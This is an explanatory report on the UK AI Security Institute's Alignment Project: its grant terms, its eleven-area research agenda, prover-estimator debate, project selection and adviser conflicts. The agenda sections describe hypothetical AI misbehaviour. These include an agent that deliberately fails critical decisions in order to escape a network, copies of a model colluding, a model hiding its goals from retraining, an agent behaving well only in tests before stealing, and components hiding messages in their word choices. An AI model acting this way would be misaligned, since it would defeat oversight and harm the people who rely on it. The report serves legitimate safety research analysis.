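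The 2025 forum post *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals* pointed out that the application page had the words "link to GFA attachment" where the standard contract should have been. Successful applicants had a week to review, sign and return the contract, and were to hold a first project meeting within two weeks after that. A week is very little time for a foreign university whose lawyers have never read a British government grant contract and can't change its terms.

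### Grants for non-profits, equity for companies

Universities and non-profits typically get grants, which they don't repay if the work goes to plan. Companies may instead get venture capital, where an investor buys a share of the company. According to the forum post, these investments range from $100,000 for a very young start-up to $1–2 million. Only some funders accept applications from companies, and the AI Security Institute warned company applicants that they would face additional terms.

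Venture capital brings in money that would never go into a grant, but it favours work that leads to something a company can sell, such as a tool that monitors AI agents for banks. A proof that some training method can't produce a deceptive model might be worth more to the world, but it has no obvious customers. Venture capital is therefore a poor way to address the shortage that justifies public funding, which is mainly in work that companies can't profit from.

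British subsidy law can limit a company's eligibility for a grant. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that an "enterprise", meaning an organisation that offers goods or services on a market, may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over the past three financial years. A university that does fundamental research is not an enterprise, and most non-profits are exempt too, but a research body that sells AI models may count as an enterprise.

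A five-person firm that sells software for testing chatbots may be ineligible for an Alignment Project grant if it has already won two British grants, totalling £320,000, that count towards the limit. This applies even if its new proposal has nothing to do with the software. A university could have received millions from British research councils and still apply for £1 million. The rule exists to stop governments from distorting competition between firms, and it has little to do with the merits of the alignment research.

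### Payment, costs and duration

The grant covers all of a project's eligible costs, so the host organisation doesn't have to find matching funds. Eligible costs include salaries, materials, travel, software and data licences, and the project's share of rent and administration. The UK AI Security Institute excludes lobbying, staff training and equipment that will mostly be used after the project ends. Applicants may add money from other sources if they declare it.

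However, the host has to pay first, because UK AISI kept the Challenge Fund's rule of paying monthly in arrears. In exceptional cases, UK AISI may make a single payment in advance.

The recommended length of a project depends on who funds it. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects that it funds directly, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. The British government's financial year, which ends on 31 March, is a likely reason for the difference. A four-month project that started in early December 2025, as originally planned, would have ended around that date.

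Four months is hardly enough time to recruit a postdoctoral researcher, let alone finish a difficult study. UK AISI treated its figure of four to six months as a recommendation, and let applicants ask for a later start or build hiring time into their plans. Some of the British money went to much longer projects. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* reports that three researchers in Germany won a two-year British government grant, which will pay for five people to work full time on whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. The recommendation may still have led some applicants in August 2025 to propose smaller projects or not to apply.

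If a project runs late, the grantee has to warn the funders. If it can't be finished, the funders hold a formal review, and may stop paying or ask for part of the money back unless the grantee has a valid reason. The contract is with the researcher's employer, so the agreement ends if she moves to another university. Young academics change jobs often, so this is a real risk in a two-year project.

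### Who owns and who may publish the results

The host organisation owns any intellectual property that the funded research creates. In return, it gives the Alignment Project a free, worldwide and non-exclusive licence to use the results. The Alignment Project can pass this licence on to others, but the UK AI Security Institute did not tell applicants who they might be. The project is a coalition that includes several AI developers, and it is unclear whether OpenAI or Microsoft could use a grantee's method without paying.

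The free licence hardly matters to most academics, since they publish their methods anyway. A small organisation that hopes to earn money from its method has more to lose, because a large company with a free licence would never become its customer. The licence benefits the public because it lets UK AISI use a good safety method, or pass it to a partner institute in Canada, even if the owner would prefer to keep it to itself.

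The rules on publication are vaguer than those on ownership. UK AISI said it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project, and told applicants to clarify the requirements with the funder before sharing results. It expected ordinary reporting rules to apply to grants, and commercial or sensitive information to be a concern mainly in venture-backed projects.

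Under one of the five selection criteria, applicants also had to explain how they would spread their findings, so they had to plan for publication before they knew which funder might have a say in it. Open publication makes grant-funded research a public good, so a promise in the call that grantees could publish unless there was a stated security reason would have been more valuable than most of the other terms. Restrictions may turn out to be rare, and there are good reasons to withhold a method for making models more dangerous.

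### How close this comes to a virtual pot

The separate contracts make the Alignment Project similar to a virtual pot, and Canada's contribution fits that model best. In *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Brooks (2026) reports that CIFAR is funding four Canadian projects under its own research programme and as part of the Alignment Project. Each project gets C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, plus computing resources and expert support. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta where two of the four lead researchers work, also says the money comes from CIFAR's programme.

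CIFAR appears to have set the grant amount itself, because its four grants are all about £90,000, while grants across the whole project range from £50,000 to £1 million. The first year of the four projects costs C$660,000. If CIFAR's contribution stays at C$1 million, the rest can fund a second year for only two of them. One of the four, led by Bei Jiang, is about estimating the rates of failures so rare that ordinary testing would never catch them, and such a study could easily need more than a year.

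The other money can fund work abroad, as the British grant to Tübingen shows. LawZero, a Montréal non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is also among the first 60 grantees but not among CIFAR's four, so presumably a funder from outside Canada is paying for it.

The Alignment Project therefore resembles a common pot in who can win funding, and a virtual pot in the paperwork afterwards. This probably explains how UK AISI signed up so many backers within seven months, since a British ministry, a Canadian charity and an American company didn't have to agree on a single contract. Some of them might have refused the terms that Open Philanthropy accepted from the US National Science Foundation, whose rules applied to every grant.

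### What the terms cost a small team abroad

This flexibility burdens grantees, especially small ones outside the UK. For example, a non-profit in Prague with three researchers might win £240,000 for a year's work, or £20,000 a month.

UK AISI checks an overseas team's legal registration and finances before paying it anything, and may reject it if the finances look unstable. A young charity that has never had a large grant could find this difficult. The team then has a week to study a contract in a foreign language and under foreign law. It can pay a lawyer a few thousand pounds to read the contract, but the lawyer can't change the standard terms.

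The team also needs cash to cover its costs until the funder pays. If it reports at the end of each month and the funder takes another month to check the report and pay, the team spends £40,000 before the first payment arrives and stays about that far behind until the project ends. In general, a grantee needs a reserve equal to its monthly cost multiplied by the number of months between starting to spend and first being paid.

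The exchange rate can make things worse. If the agreement fixes the grant in pounds while the team pays salaries in Czech crowns, a 5% fall in the pound cuts the grant's value by £12,000, or more than half a month's work. If the project has a collaborator in Warsaw, the Prague team also carries the risk that the collaborator fails to deliver, because the funders pay only the host organisation and hold it responsible for everyone it works with.

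UK AISI did make some allowances. Independent researchers can apply, and the institute may match them with a host organisation that handles the grant. A host solves the registration problem and probably the cash problem, though it may want part of the budget. Reporting is meant to be proportionate to a grant's size and length, but it typically includes a monthly call with a research sponsor, the UK AISI researcher who follows the project. The team in Prague can also ask for the single advance payment, but it won't know until late in the process whether its case is exceptional enough.

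Making advance payment the normal rule for small non-profits would cost little. If UK AISI paid this team three months ahead, £60,000 would be at risk. Even if one such team in twenty collapsed and returned none of the advance, the average loss would be £3,000 per grant, a little over 1% of the budget. That seems a small cost for a programme that set out to attract people who had never worked on alignment, since many of them will have no experienced grants office.

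## Setting the research agenda

The Alignment Project's funders used their own contracts and could add their own criteria, but they used one shared list of problems to recruit researchers. UK AISI built the list around two questions: how to stop harmful actions that a system attempts (control), and how to design systems that don't attempt them (alignment).

Control work still helps if alignment fails. But monitors and restrictions probably become less reliable as AI systems surpass the abilities of the people and programs overseeing them, so control alone may not be enough for the most advanced systems.

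### The eleven research areas

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* covers eleven areas, each with its own list of problems. AISI ordered the areas roughly from most theoretical to most empirical.

| Area | What it could contribute |
|---|---|
| Information theory and cryptography | Ways to detect hidden messages between AI systems and to check claims without trusting their source |
| Computational complexity theory | Proofs of when a weak supervisor can rely on a stronger system |
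| Economic theory and game theory | Rules under which a system with its own goals still does what people want |
| Probabilistic methods | Better estimates of uncertainty, including the chance of rare failures |
| Learning theory | Predictions of what a model learns in training and how it will act in new situations |
| Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning | Limits on how badly a system trained by rewards can behave |
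| Cognitive science | Knowledge of the mistakes that human judges make again and again |
| Interpretability | Evidence about a model's knowledge and aims from its internal workings |
| Benchmark design and evaluation | Tests of alignment that a model can't easily game |
| Methods for post-training and elicitation | Later-stage training that makes models more honest, and ways to bring out what they can do |
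| AI control | Restrictions and monitoring for systems that may be hostile |

The UK AI Security Institute's alignment and control teams drew up the agenda with collaborators, and the institute named seven outside advisers to guide it. The advisers include the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, the machine learning researcher Zico Kolter and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the control research group Redwood Research. The agenda covers some areas in far more detail than others, and its complexity theory list has ten open problems just on debate between AI systems. The institute said this reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on, not which areas mattered most. Applicants could also propose work outside the agenda.

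The Alignment Project chose areas that its staff thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". This fits the economic case for public funding, which is strongest for work that others neglect. However, the people who judged these areas underrated had a stake in some of them. Irving, then chief scientist, had helped invent AI safety debate in 2018. His judgement may be right, but a funder without his history might have given debate less space.

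The agenda is divided by academic discipline because it follows a strategy that UK AISI's alignment team published in May 2025. The team takes a promising approach to alignment and writes out the full argument that it would make a system safe. It tries to restate each gap in the argument as a problem in an existing field, then looks for experts in that field and pays them to solve it. For example, a complexity theorist can improve a bound in a proof about debate without having trained a language model. UK AISI thought the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists.

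The team started with honesty because a deceptive system can hide whatever its supervisors most need to know. If a system is honest, people could ask it whether its plan might hurt anyone. Honesty is also easier to define than most other parts of alignment, and people can check it in some cases.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Debate is a form of scalable oversight, in which people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable ones. Suppose an AI system writes a long program that no engineer has time to check. A second system looks for mistakes and claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function, and they argue until they disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses. An engineer can look that up in a minute. The system that was right wins, and the developer uses the result to train both.

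Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei gave a mathematical argument for this in 2018. They proved that a judge with little computing power can get correct answers to much harder problems by watching two debaters argue. But they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw in a false argument.

Real debaters can't always find the flaw in an opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update*. In a June 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled that Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was to make a long, complicated argument for a false answer. The honest debater suspected a mistake but couldn't find it, and the dishonest debater replied that anyone who knew of a flaw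 should be able to point to it.

Prime numbers give a cleaner example. Computers can quickly test whether a huge number is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a number that isn't. A dishonest debater can claim that the product of two huge primes is itself prime, split the range where the smaller factor could lie into ten parts, and say of each part that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows from the quick test that one of these ten statements is false. To win, it has to pick the part that contains the factor, then the right tenth of that part, and so on. If it guesses, it gets through six rounds about once in a million debates.

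### What prover-estimator debate proves

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of debate so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, argues for an answer, while the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
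2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, which together imply a new probability for the original one. If the two probabilities differ, the prover gains when it named the direction of the error correctly and loses when it named the wrong one. The estimator's score is always the reverse.
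4. The prover picks one smaller claim, and they repeat the process. The stakes rise each round, and in the last round a human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the ten statements a 10% chance of being the only false one, which is consistent with its estimate that the number is not prime. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick a true statement, which the estimator gave a 90% chance of being true. The estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover uses the same trick again, the next error is about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument that would have won under the old rules.

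Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can split the question into claims it knows how to answer and its argument is stable. Second, an honest estimator with not much more computing power than the prover can limit a dishonest prover's average reward, even if the argument is unstable. If the prover and estimator both play well enough and suitable arguments almost always exist, the prover answers more than a fraction 1−5ε of questions correctly, where ε is small.

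An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubt about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, when each part has at most a probability *e* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ times *e* of being wrong. A lower ρ therefore means a more stable argument. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, critics must overturn a quarter of these supporting studies to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. In a mathematical proof with 100 steps, one bad step is enough to undermine the conclusion. If each step has a 1% chance of error and the errors never coincide, the conclusion is certain to be undermined, so ρ = 100.

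Stability also affects how many debates training takes. If a debate has six rounds with ten claims in each, random checking takes about a million debates to catch one flaw. With ρ = 4, a useful training signal takes on the order of 4⁶, or about 4,000 debates.

The new rules err on the side of caution, because the estimator can defeat any unstable argument, including a correct one. As a result, people can't use this kind of debate to confirm some true answers, even if both systems already have them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical claims as proofs that a computer checks, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

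The proof also assumes that the human judgement in the last round is correct. Otherwise, a prover could steer every debate towards a topic on which people are reliably wrong. A good estimator exists in theory, but the proof's procedure for building one needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. The estimator's computing needs also rise very fast with the number of claims per round, *q*. One factor in the formula is 2³ᵠ, which is 64 for two claims and over a billion for ten.

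The 2025 version's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 revision. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* had listed whether this was the right definition as an open problem. The episode supports UK AISI's view that outside theorists can make progress on such problems, although the acknowledgements credit other funders for two of the three.

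### When a system can choose its failures

Even a perfect version of debate would leave some wrong answers. The guarantees UK AISI hopes for are asymptotic, meaning that training gives the desired behaviour if it has enough data, time and computing power. In practice this usually means good behaviour in all but a small fraction ε of cases. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* explains that the danger from the remaining cases depends on which ones they are.

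Suppose a company uses an AI agent to approve or reject changes to its software. The agent makes a million decisions a year, and the developer has shown that it decides correctly in 99.9% of cases, so ε = 0.001, which allows 1,000 wrong decisions. Ten of the million are critical, because a wrong decision would let the agent copy itself out of the company's network.

If the mistakes are random, the chance that any of the ten goes wrong is about 1%. But an agent that is trying to escape, and can recognise the ten critical decisions, can get all ten wrong and the other 999,990 right. Its error rate would be 0.001%, a hundredth of what the guarantee allows. Testing probably won't reveal the problem, since a random sample of 10,000 decisions has less than a one in ten chance of including any of the critical ten.

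The developer could try to reduce ε, but ε would have to fall below one in a million to rule out even one wrong decision. UK AISI instead asks whether researchers can limit what a system is able to do when it fails, or train it to pass doubtful cases to a person.

Another option is to combine several answers. If three copies of the agent vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in only about three of the million decisions. But three copies of one model could easily recognise the same ten decisions and vote the same way, so the calculation doesn't hold if the copies share a goal.

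Learning theorists could also help explain how a model comes to have such a goal. Training data cover only a small part of the situations a model will meet, and countless patterns of behaviour fit the same data. The training method and the model's design influence which pattern it learns. If theorists could predict this, a developer might stop or change a training run before the model became deceptive.

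### An incentive problem from economics

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules so that people who pursue their own interests, and know things the rule-maker doesn't, still produce the result the rule-maker wants. AI developers face the same problem with a system that may have goals of its own. Training rewards act as incentives, as pay does for an employee, and the developer doesn't know everything the system could do to earn them.

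UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* discusses a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. He showed that an employer who doesn't know all of an employee's options gets the best guaranteed outcome by paying the employee a fixed share of the output.

For instance, a factory owner pays her manager 30% of the profit. She knows of one plan, which would earn £100,000 and take effort the manager values at £10,000. He would gain £20,000 from it, and she would keep £70,000. The manager may know other plans, but he will choose one only if he gains at least £20,000 from it. His 30% share must then be at least £20,000, so the profit must be at least £66,667. The owner can therefore be sure of getting at least £46,667 without knowing what the other plans are.

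This guarantee holds only if no plan can badly hurt the owner. Suppose the manager could skip safety inspections. This takes no effort and raises the profit to £150,000, but it creates a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the owner £50 million. The manager would skip them because he would earn £45,000. The owner would get £105,000 but face an expected loss of £500,000 from the accident risk.

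The owner could take control of the maintenance budget away from the manager. If this cut the profit from the honest plan to £80,000, her share would fall from £70,000 to £56,000. The restriction would be worth the cost if there was more than about a 3% chance that he would otherwise skip inspections. UK AISI asks for the best general rule for this trade-off between safety and usefulness. The best rule depends on how likely the AI system is to find and take the harmful option, and nobody can estimate that well for advanced AI.

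The comparison with an employee is also imperfect because a developer can change a system's goals through further training. A system that knows this has a reason to hide its goals, a problem that economists studying factory managers can usually ignore.

### From theorems to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues outline a possible safety case for a system trained through debate, in which a developer would have to defend four claims.

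| Claim | Research that could support it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training taught the system to play the debate game well | Learning theory | A system may hold back its best moves so that training doesn't reinforce them |
| The game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well | Complexity theory, cognitive science | Unstable arguments and mistaken human judges |
| The system behaves in a similar way after release | Learning theory, interpretability | Situations that never came up in training |
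| Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety | Control, economics | A system that chooses when to fail |

The theorem about prover-estimator debate supports only the second claim. If each of the four claims has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the whole argument has about a 66% chance of holding. A perfect proof of the second claim would raise this to about 73%. This is a reason to fund several disciplines at once, since a result in complexity theory would not make a system safe by itself.

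Buhl and colleagues concede that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also criticises how AI researchers use safety cases. Engineers in industries where failures can kill people use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a product's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly tried to justify a finished model at release. This is a serious objection to approving a system based on such an argument, but it matters less for an agenda that uses the argument to find research problems.

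### The dispute over theory and experiment

Supporters of theory point out that developers can only experiment on the models they have, while the worry is about later ones. Irving gave 80,000 Hours the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. The team had trained it to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but when they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may carry good behaviour over to new tasks more reliably, but thinks it unwise to count on this. He also said that when current models debate, their reasoning breaks down after a few turns. Experiments with them therefore can't show what would happen in a long debate between much stronger systems, but a theorist can at least model such a debate and look for failures.

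A theory-heavy agenda also avoids funding work that companies already do. When Irving left the institute in 2026, he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that safety teams at AI companies try only a fairly narrow range of strategies. He wants researchers to try many approaches to alignment because he doesn't think any single one is likely to work. Goldwasser and another adviser, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, argue for provable guarantees because alignment has to hold even when an attacker, or the system itself, searches for the cases that testers missed.

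But the work is slow, and AI developers release several new generations of models in the time it takes. Irving and his co-authors proposed debate in 2018, Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020, and the partial solution came in 2025 with an error that took another year to fix. In June 2026 Irving said there was still no good solution.

The theorems are also far from covering the models people use. In 2026, Irving and several UK AISI alignment researchers founded a non-profit called Resolution to combine theory with experiments. They acknowledge that no existing theory non-profit has changed how developers build their most advanced models. The guarantees they want exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't plan to prove any for neural networks. It hopes to bring practice close to its theorems' assumptions, even where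 they don't strictly hold. It is hard to say how much confidence a theorem gives when its assumptions are only roughly true.

The UK AI Security Institute's short grants, paid only after milestone reports, make this worse. A mathematician can't promise a proof by March the way an experimental team can promise a dataset. A second round is unlikely in 2026, so she may also have no obvious next grant, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

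Resolution's founders have also cast some doubt on handing out problems to separate teams. In 2025 UK AISI's alignment team wrote that most of its theoretical questions didn't depend on progress on the others. A year later, some of the same people argued that the fields needed to mix within one organisation, because separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months would complete too few exchanges before superintelligence arrives. Both claims may be true if outsiders can solve well-defined problems but only a close group can work out which problems to define.

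AI may speed up the mathematics. Resolution expects to rely heavily on models that can already help with research-level proofs. But its founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and the first version of prover-estimator debate went wrong because of a poor definition.

UK AISI wants experiments as well as theory. In some, a non-expert would work with a model and try to match an expert. In others, one team would secretly train a model to misbehave and a second team would try to correct it. Barnes found obfuscated arguments through an experiment, and theorists then explained them.

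For a programme with short grants, the best projects may be those that test the assumptions behind the theorems. Within months, a team could collect a few hundred real arguments from medicine, law and engineering, slightly change the evidence for each, and count how often the conclusion changes. If most arguments were stable, prover-estimator debate would be worth trying on a large scale. If most were not, theorists would know to look for a different method.

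## Selecting projects and handling conflicts of interest

UK AISI received more than 800 applications and could fund 60. It selected projects in two stages. Anyone eligible could submit a short form, and UK AISI then invited about one applicant in eight to submit a full proposal.

### The first stage

Applicants first confirmed they were eligible, then filled in an expression of interest. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for the deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed five earlier research outputs and picked the research area that fitted best.

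Asking for a short expression of interest first saves applicants a lot of work when most of them will be rejected. If an expression of interest takes two days to write and a full proposal takes ten, 800 expressions of interest and 101 full proposals take about 2,600 working days in total. Full proposals from all 800 applicants would take 8,000.

The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant. Doctoral students could therefore lead a project only if their university employed them, which is common in Germany but not in Britain.

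Reviewers judged each application on five criteria:

| Criterion | What the applicant had to show |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the project's aims |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives and methods, and a realistic plan for the time and money |
| Innovation | A new approach that goes beyond small improvements to existing work |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs, and a way for them to reach people who can use them |
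| Capacity | A team with the expertise and track record to deliver, and a reasonable budget |

The UK AI Security Institute said that an application had to pass all five and that it would assess the short forms "holistically". It also said that asking for more money would not count against an applicant who could justify it.

Requiring proposals to pass every criterion keeps out those with one serious weakness, but it also rejects good proposals when reviewers make mistakes. If a good proposal has a 90% chance of passing each of the five criteria, and the judgements are independent, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all. The actual loss should be smaller, because real judgements are probably not independent. A reviewer who likes a proposal tends to like most things about it.

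The rule could also work against risky research. A mathematician might have a 10% chance of proving a theorem worth 50 times as much as a competent new dataset. On average, her project would be worth five times as much as the dataset, but a reviewer could fail it on feasibility or question whether it has tangible outputs. The published wording doesn't force this result, because it requires a realistic plan, not a high chance of success. UK AISI also said it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits.

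The research sponsors, the UK AISI researchers who would later help shortlisted applicants, read the first-stage applications. The institute planned to give applicants the results on 17 September 2025, one week after the deadline. If two people each spent 15 minutes on each form, the reading would take 400 hours, or a full working week for ten people. Some applicants must have applied early, but probably not many.

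### The second stage

Each shortlisted applicant then had three to four weeks to write a full proposal with a sponsor's help. The sponsor could comment on the scope, methods, risks and budget, and checked the proposal before the applicant submitted it. This probably helped people from other fields, who might have a good theorem but no clear idea of how it would make an AI system safer.

It also gave sponsors a reason to want their own applicants to win. UK AISI therefore kept sponsors off the final assessment panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias", and did not let them tell applicants the result. The panel made recommendations, and a separate selection board made the decisions.

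This separation protected only the last step. The sponsors had rejected about 700 applications after reading the short forms, and the panel and board rejected another 41, so about 94% of rejections came before the independent panel saw any applications. The panel was independent of the sponsors, but UK AISI did not say whether the panel's members were independent of the institute. If UK AISI's researchers favoured certain approaches too strongly, the later reviewers couldn't have brought back alternatives that had already been rejected.

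UK AISI did not give unsuccessful applicants individual feedback. It told them they could revise their proposals and apply again in a later round, but a similar round is unlikely in 2026.

### Success rates and the delay

The AI Security Institute counted applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

| Stage | Proposals | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
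| Expression of interest | Over 800 | | 100% |
| Shortlist | 101 | About 13% | About 13% |
| Grant | 60 | 59% | About 7.5% |

The first stage was by far the harder one. Once on the shortlist, an applicant had a better than even chance of a grant.

The winners came from only eight countries, which is partly an effect of small numbers. At a success rate of 7.5%, a country that sent ten applications as good as the rest would have a 46% chance of winning nothing. To find out whether reviewers favoured some countries, one would need to know how many applications each country sent and how good they were.

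The government announced the grants on 20 February 2026, three months later than planned. At least some winners knew sooner, since the ELLIS Institute Tübingen announced its grant on 10 February. UK AISI had promised an answer within three to five weeks of the deadline for full proposals, but the Tübingen announcement came almost 17 weeks after it. Seeking more funding probably caused much of the delay.

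### Three projects that UK AISI singled out

UK AISI described three of the 60 projects in some detail to show how varied they are.

**Scientist AI.** LawZero, Bengio's non-profit in Montréal, is trying to build an AI system that is safe by design. One part of the project keeps track of where information on the web comes from and how far to trust it. For example, if a company states in a press release that a bridge is safe, an ordinary language model may learn "the bridge is safe", whereas LawZero's system should learn something closer to "the company claims that the bridge is safe". LawZero hopes this will help the model separate fact from opinion and make it less likely to pick up bad behaviour from the way people talk online.

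The other part splits the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so it should have no plans or goals of its own that could give it a reason to deceive anyone.

The approach depends on the written reasoning being the real reasoning. If the two components learned to pass information through odd word choices, people could read every message and still miss that information. It is also unclear how much agency a system needs to be useful. A checker that only answers questions may be safe, but customers increasingly want systems that do things for them, and a developer could build an agent on top of the checker.

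The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying mechanism design and the related field of information design, which studies who should know what. They are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs follow. They are also studying "memory design", because a developer can make an AI system forget things, which an employer can't do with an employee.

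A simple example, not from their project, shows why forgetting could help. A company gives an AI agent nine test tasks and then one real task. If the agent remembers the first nine and knows the schedule, it can behave well in the tests and steal money in the tenth task. If the company wipes the agent's memory after each task, and the tasks look the same, the agent can only give each one a 10% chance of being real. Suppose it gains *g* by stealing in a real task and loses *l* if it is caught in a test. Stealing then benefits the agent on average only if 0.1*g* is larger than 0.9*l*, so the gain must be more than nine times the loss.

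But an agent that forgets everything is a poor assistant, so the company has to give up some usefulness for this safety. The example also fails if the agent can tell a test from a real task by other signs. The Tübingen researchers are studying this ability and plan to develop ways to measure and reduce it.

**Predictable training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training to reduce its errors. Training is like a ball rolling over a landscape where lower ground means fewer errors. With a normal optimiser, the ball loses energy and settles in a valley that is hard to predict. Two valleys may be equally low even though the model behaves honestly in one and only appears to in the other.

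Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball loses no energy. Its movements follow a known probability distribution, so researchers can in principle calculate how likely training is to end in a particular kind of region. The project will test this on models of a meaningful size, and will test whether developers can use the method to steer training towards aligned solutions when misaligned ones are simpler.

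To steer training towards aligned models, the researchers would have to know which regions contain them, and a better optimiser doesn't supply that knowledge. The project will also examine whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. AI companies would pay for that themselves, so the case for public money depends on the steering work.

### The rest of the portfolio

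UK AISI's award announcement links to a full list of grantees but gives no totals by country, discipline or type of institution, and no figure for people new to alignment. Funders and host institutions have described at least eleven of the 60 projects, including these three. The other eight are:

| Leaders | Host | Main approach | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhijing Jin | University of Toronto, Canada | Game theory | Guarantees against misbehaviour when several AI agents work together |
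| Linglong Kong | University of Alberta, Canada | Statistics | Find out whether further training can reliably correct a model that resists it |
| Bei Jiang | University of Alberta, Canada | Statistics | Estimate the rates of very rare failures |
| Yonatan Kahn | University of Toronto, Canada | Physics | Test what models learn, using simulated particle physics |
| Ben Van Roy | Stanford University, US | Mathematical modelling | Describe how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system |
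| John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Stanford University, US | Statistics | Find out what data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences |
| Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Toulouse School of Economics, France, and Northwestern University, US | Economics | Design interactions between people and AI systems that may be misaligned |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Germany | Computer science | Measure and reduce models' awareness of being tested |

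The four Canadian projects in the table are the ones Brooks describes as paid for through CIFAR. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* is the source for the two Stanford projects, and Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) is the source for the economics project.

Kahn's project shows what a researcher from outside AI can contribute. When a model learns from ordinary text, nobody knows the true structure behind the data, so it is hard to tell whether the model has found it. In a simulated particle collision, physicists choose the masses and forces and can then check whether the model has inferred them or only learned to imitate the data.

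Of these eleven projects, five are in Canada, four are in the US, one is in Germany and one is split between France and the US. Nine are led from universities, one from a research institute and one from a non-profit. These proportions can't be applied to all 60 projects, because CIFAR announced its four grants together and one Stanford department announced two together. None of the eleven is British, although a fund led by a British institute has very likely made some grants in the UK.

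The number of grantees who are new to alignment is also hard to determine. LawZero and the Tübingen groups already worked on AI safety. Bergemann and Morris are established economic theorists and Kahn works with particle physics, so they fit UK AISI's aim of recruiting experts from other fields. A reliable count would require checking all 60 teams' earlier publications.

In its guidance, UK AISI welcomed people "just beginning to explore" the research areas, but it also told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. An established economist who is new to AI can point to decades of successful research, which a software engineer who has taught herself alignment usually can't do. The programme was therefore open to new ideas from established scientists, but much less open to people at the start of a research career.

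### Advisers with other roles

Some of the Alignment Project's seven advisers have ties to organisations with a stake in it. Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted at the launch. OpenAI became a funder seven months later. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, whose models grantees may want to study. Shlegeris's Redwood Research works on control, one of the areas eligible for funding under the call.

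Whether these ties matter depends on what the advisers do, and the official descriptions differ. The launch announcement, partly reproduced in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), said the project was "guided" by its advisory board. In February 2026 the UK government said it was "led by" the board. On the project's website, the AI Security Institute gives the advisers the narrower task of guiding its direction and research focus.

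The published selection rules mention sponsors, a panel, a selection board and the funders, but give advisers no role in choosing projects. The advisers probably helped to shape the agenda and did not vote on grants, although the rules don't exclude them from reviewing. UK AISI also told applicants that its advisers might provide expert support to successful projects.

There is no evidence that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero. A strong application from LawZero would not be surprising, since a researcher with the reputation to be an obvious adviser also tends to attract good staff and produce good proposals. When UK AISI announced the project, it named him as LawZero's founder but did not mention that he also advises the Alignment Project, or explain how it had handled the overlap. If he had no part in the decision, one sentence saying so would have addressed most of the concern.

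Kolter's position is less awkward in this round because OpenAI joined after UK AISI had drawn up its shortlist. He could hardly have favoured a funder when the agenda was written, unless he already expected OpenAI to join. His position would matter more in a second round, when an OpenAI board member could advise on the research priorities of a fund that OpenAI helps to pay for and that supports research on systems like OpenAI's. In its February list of advisers, the government gave his university post but not his seat on OpenAI's board.

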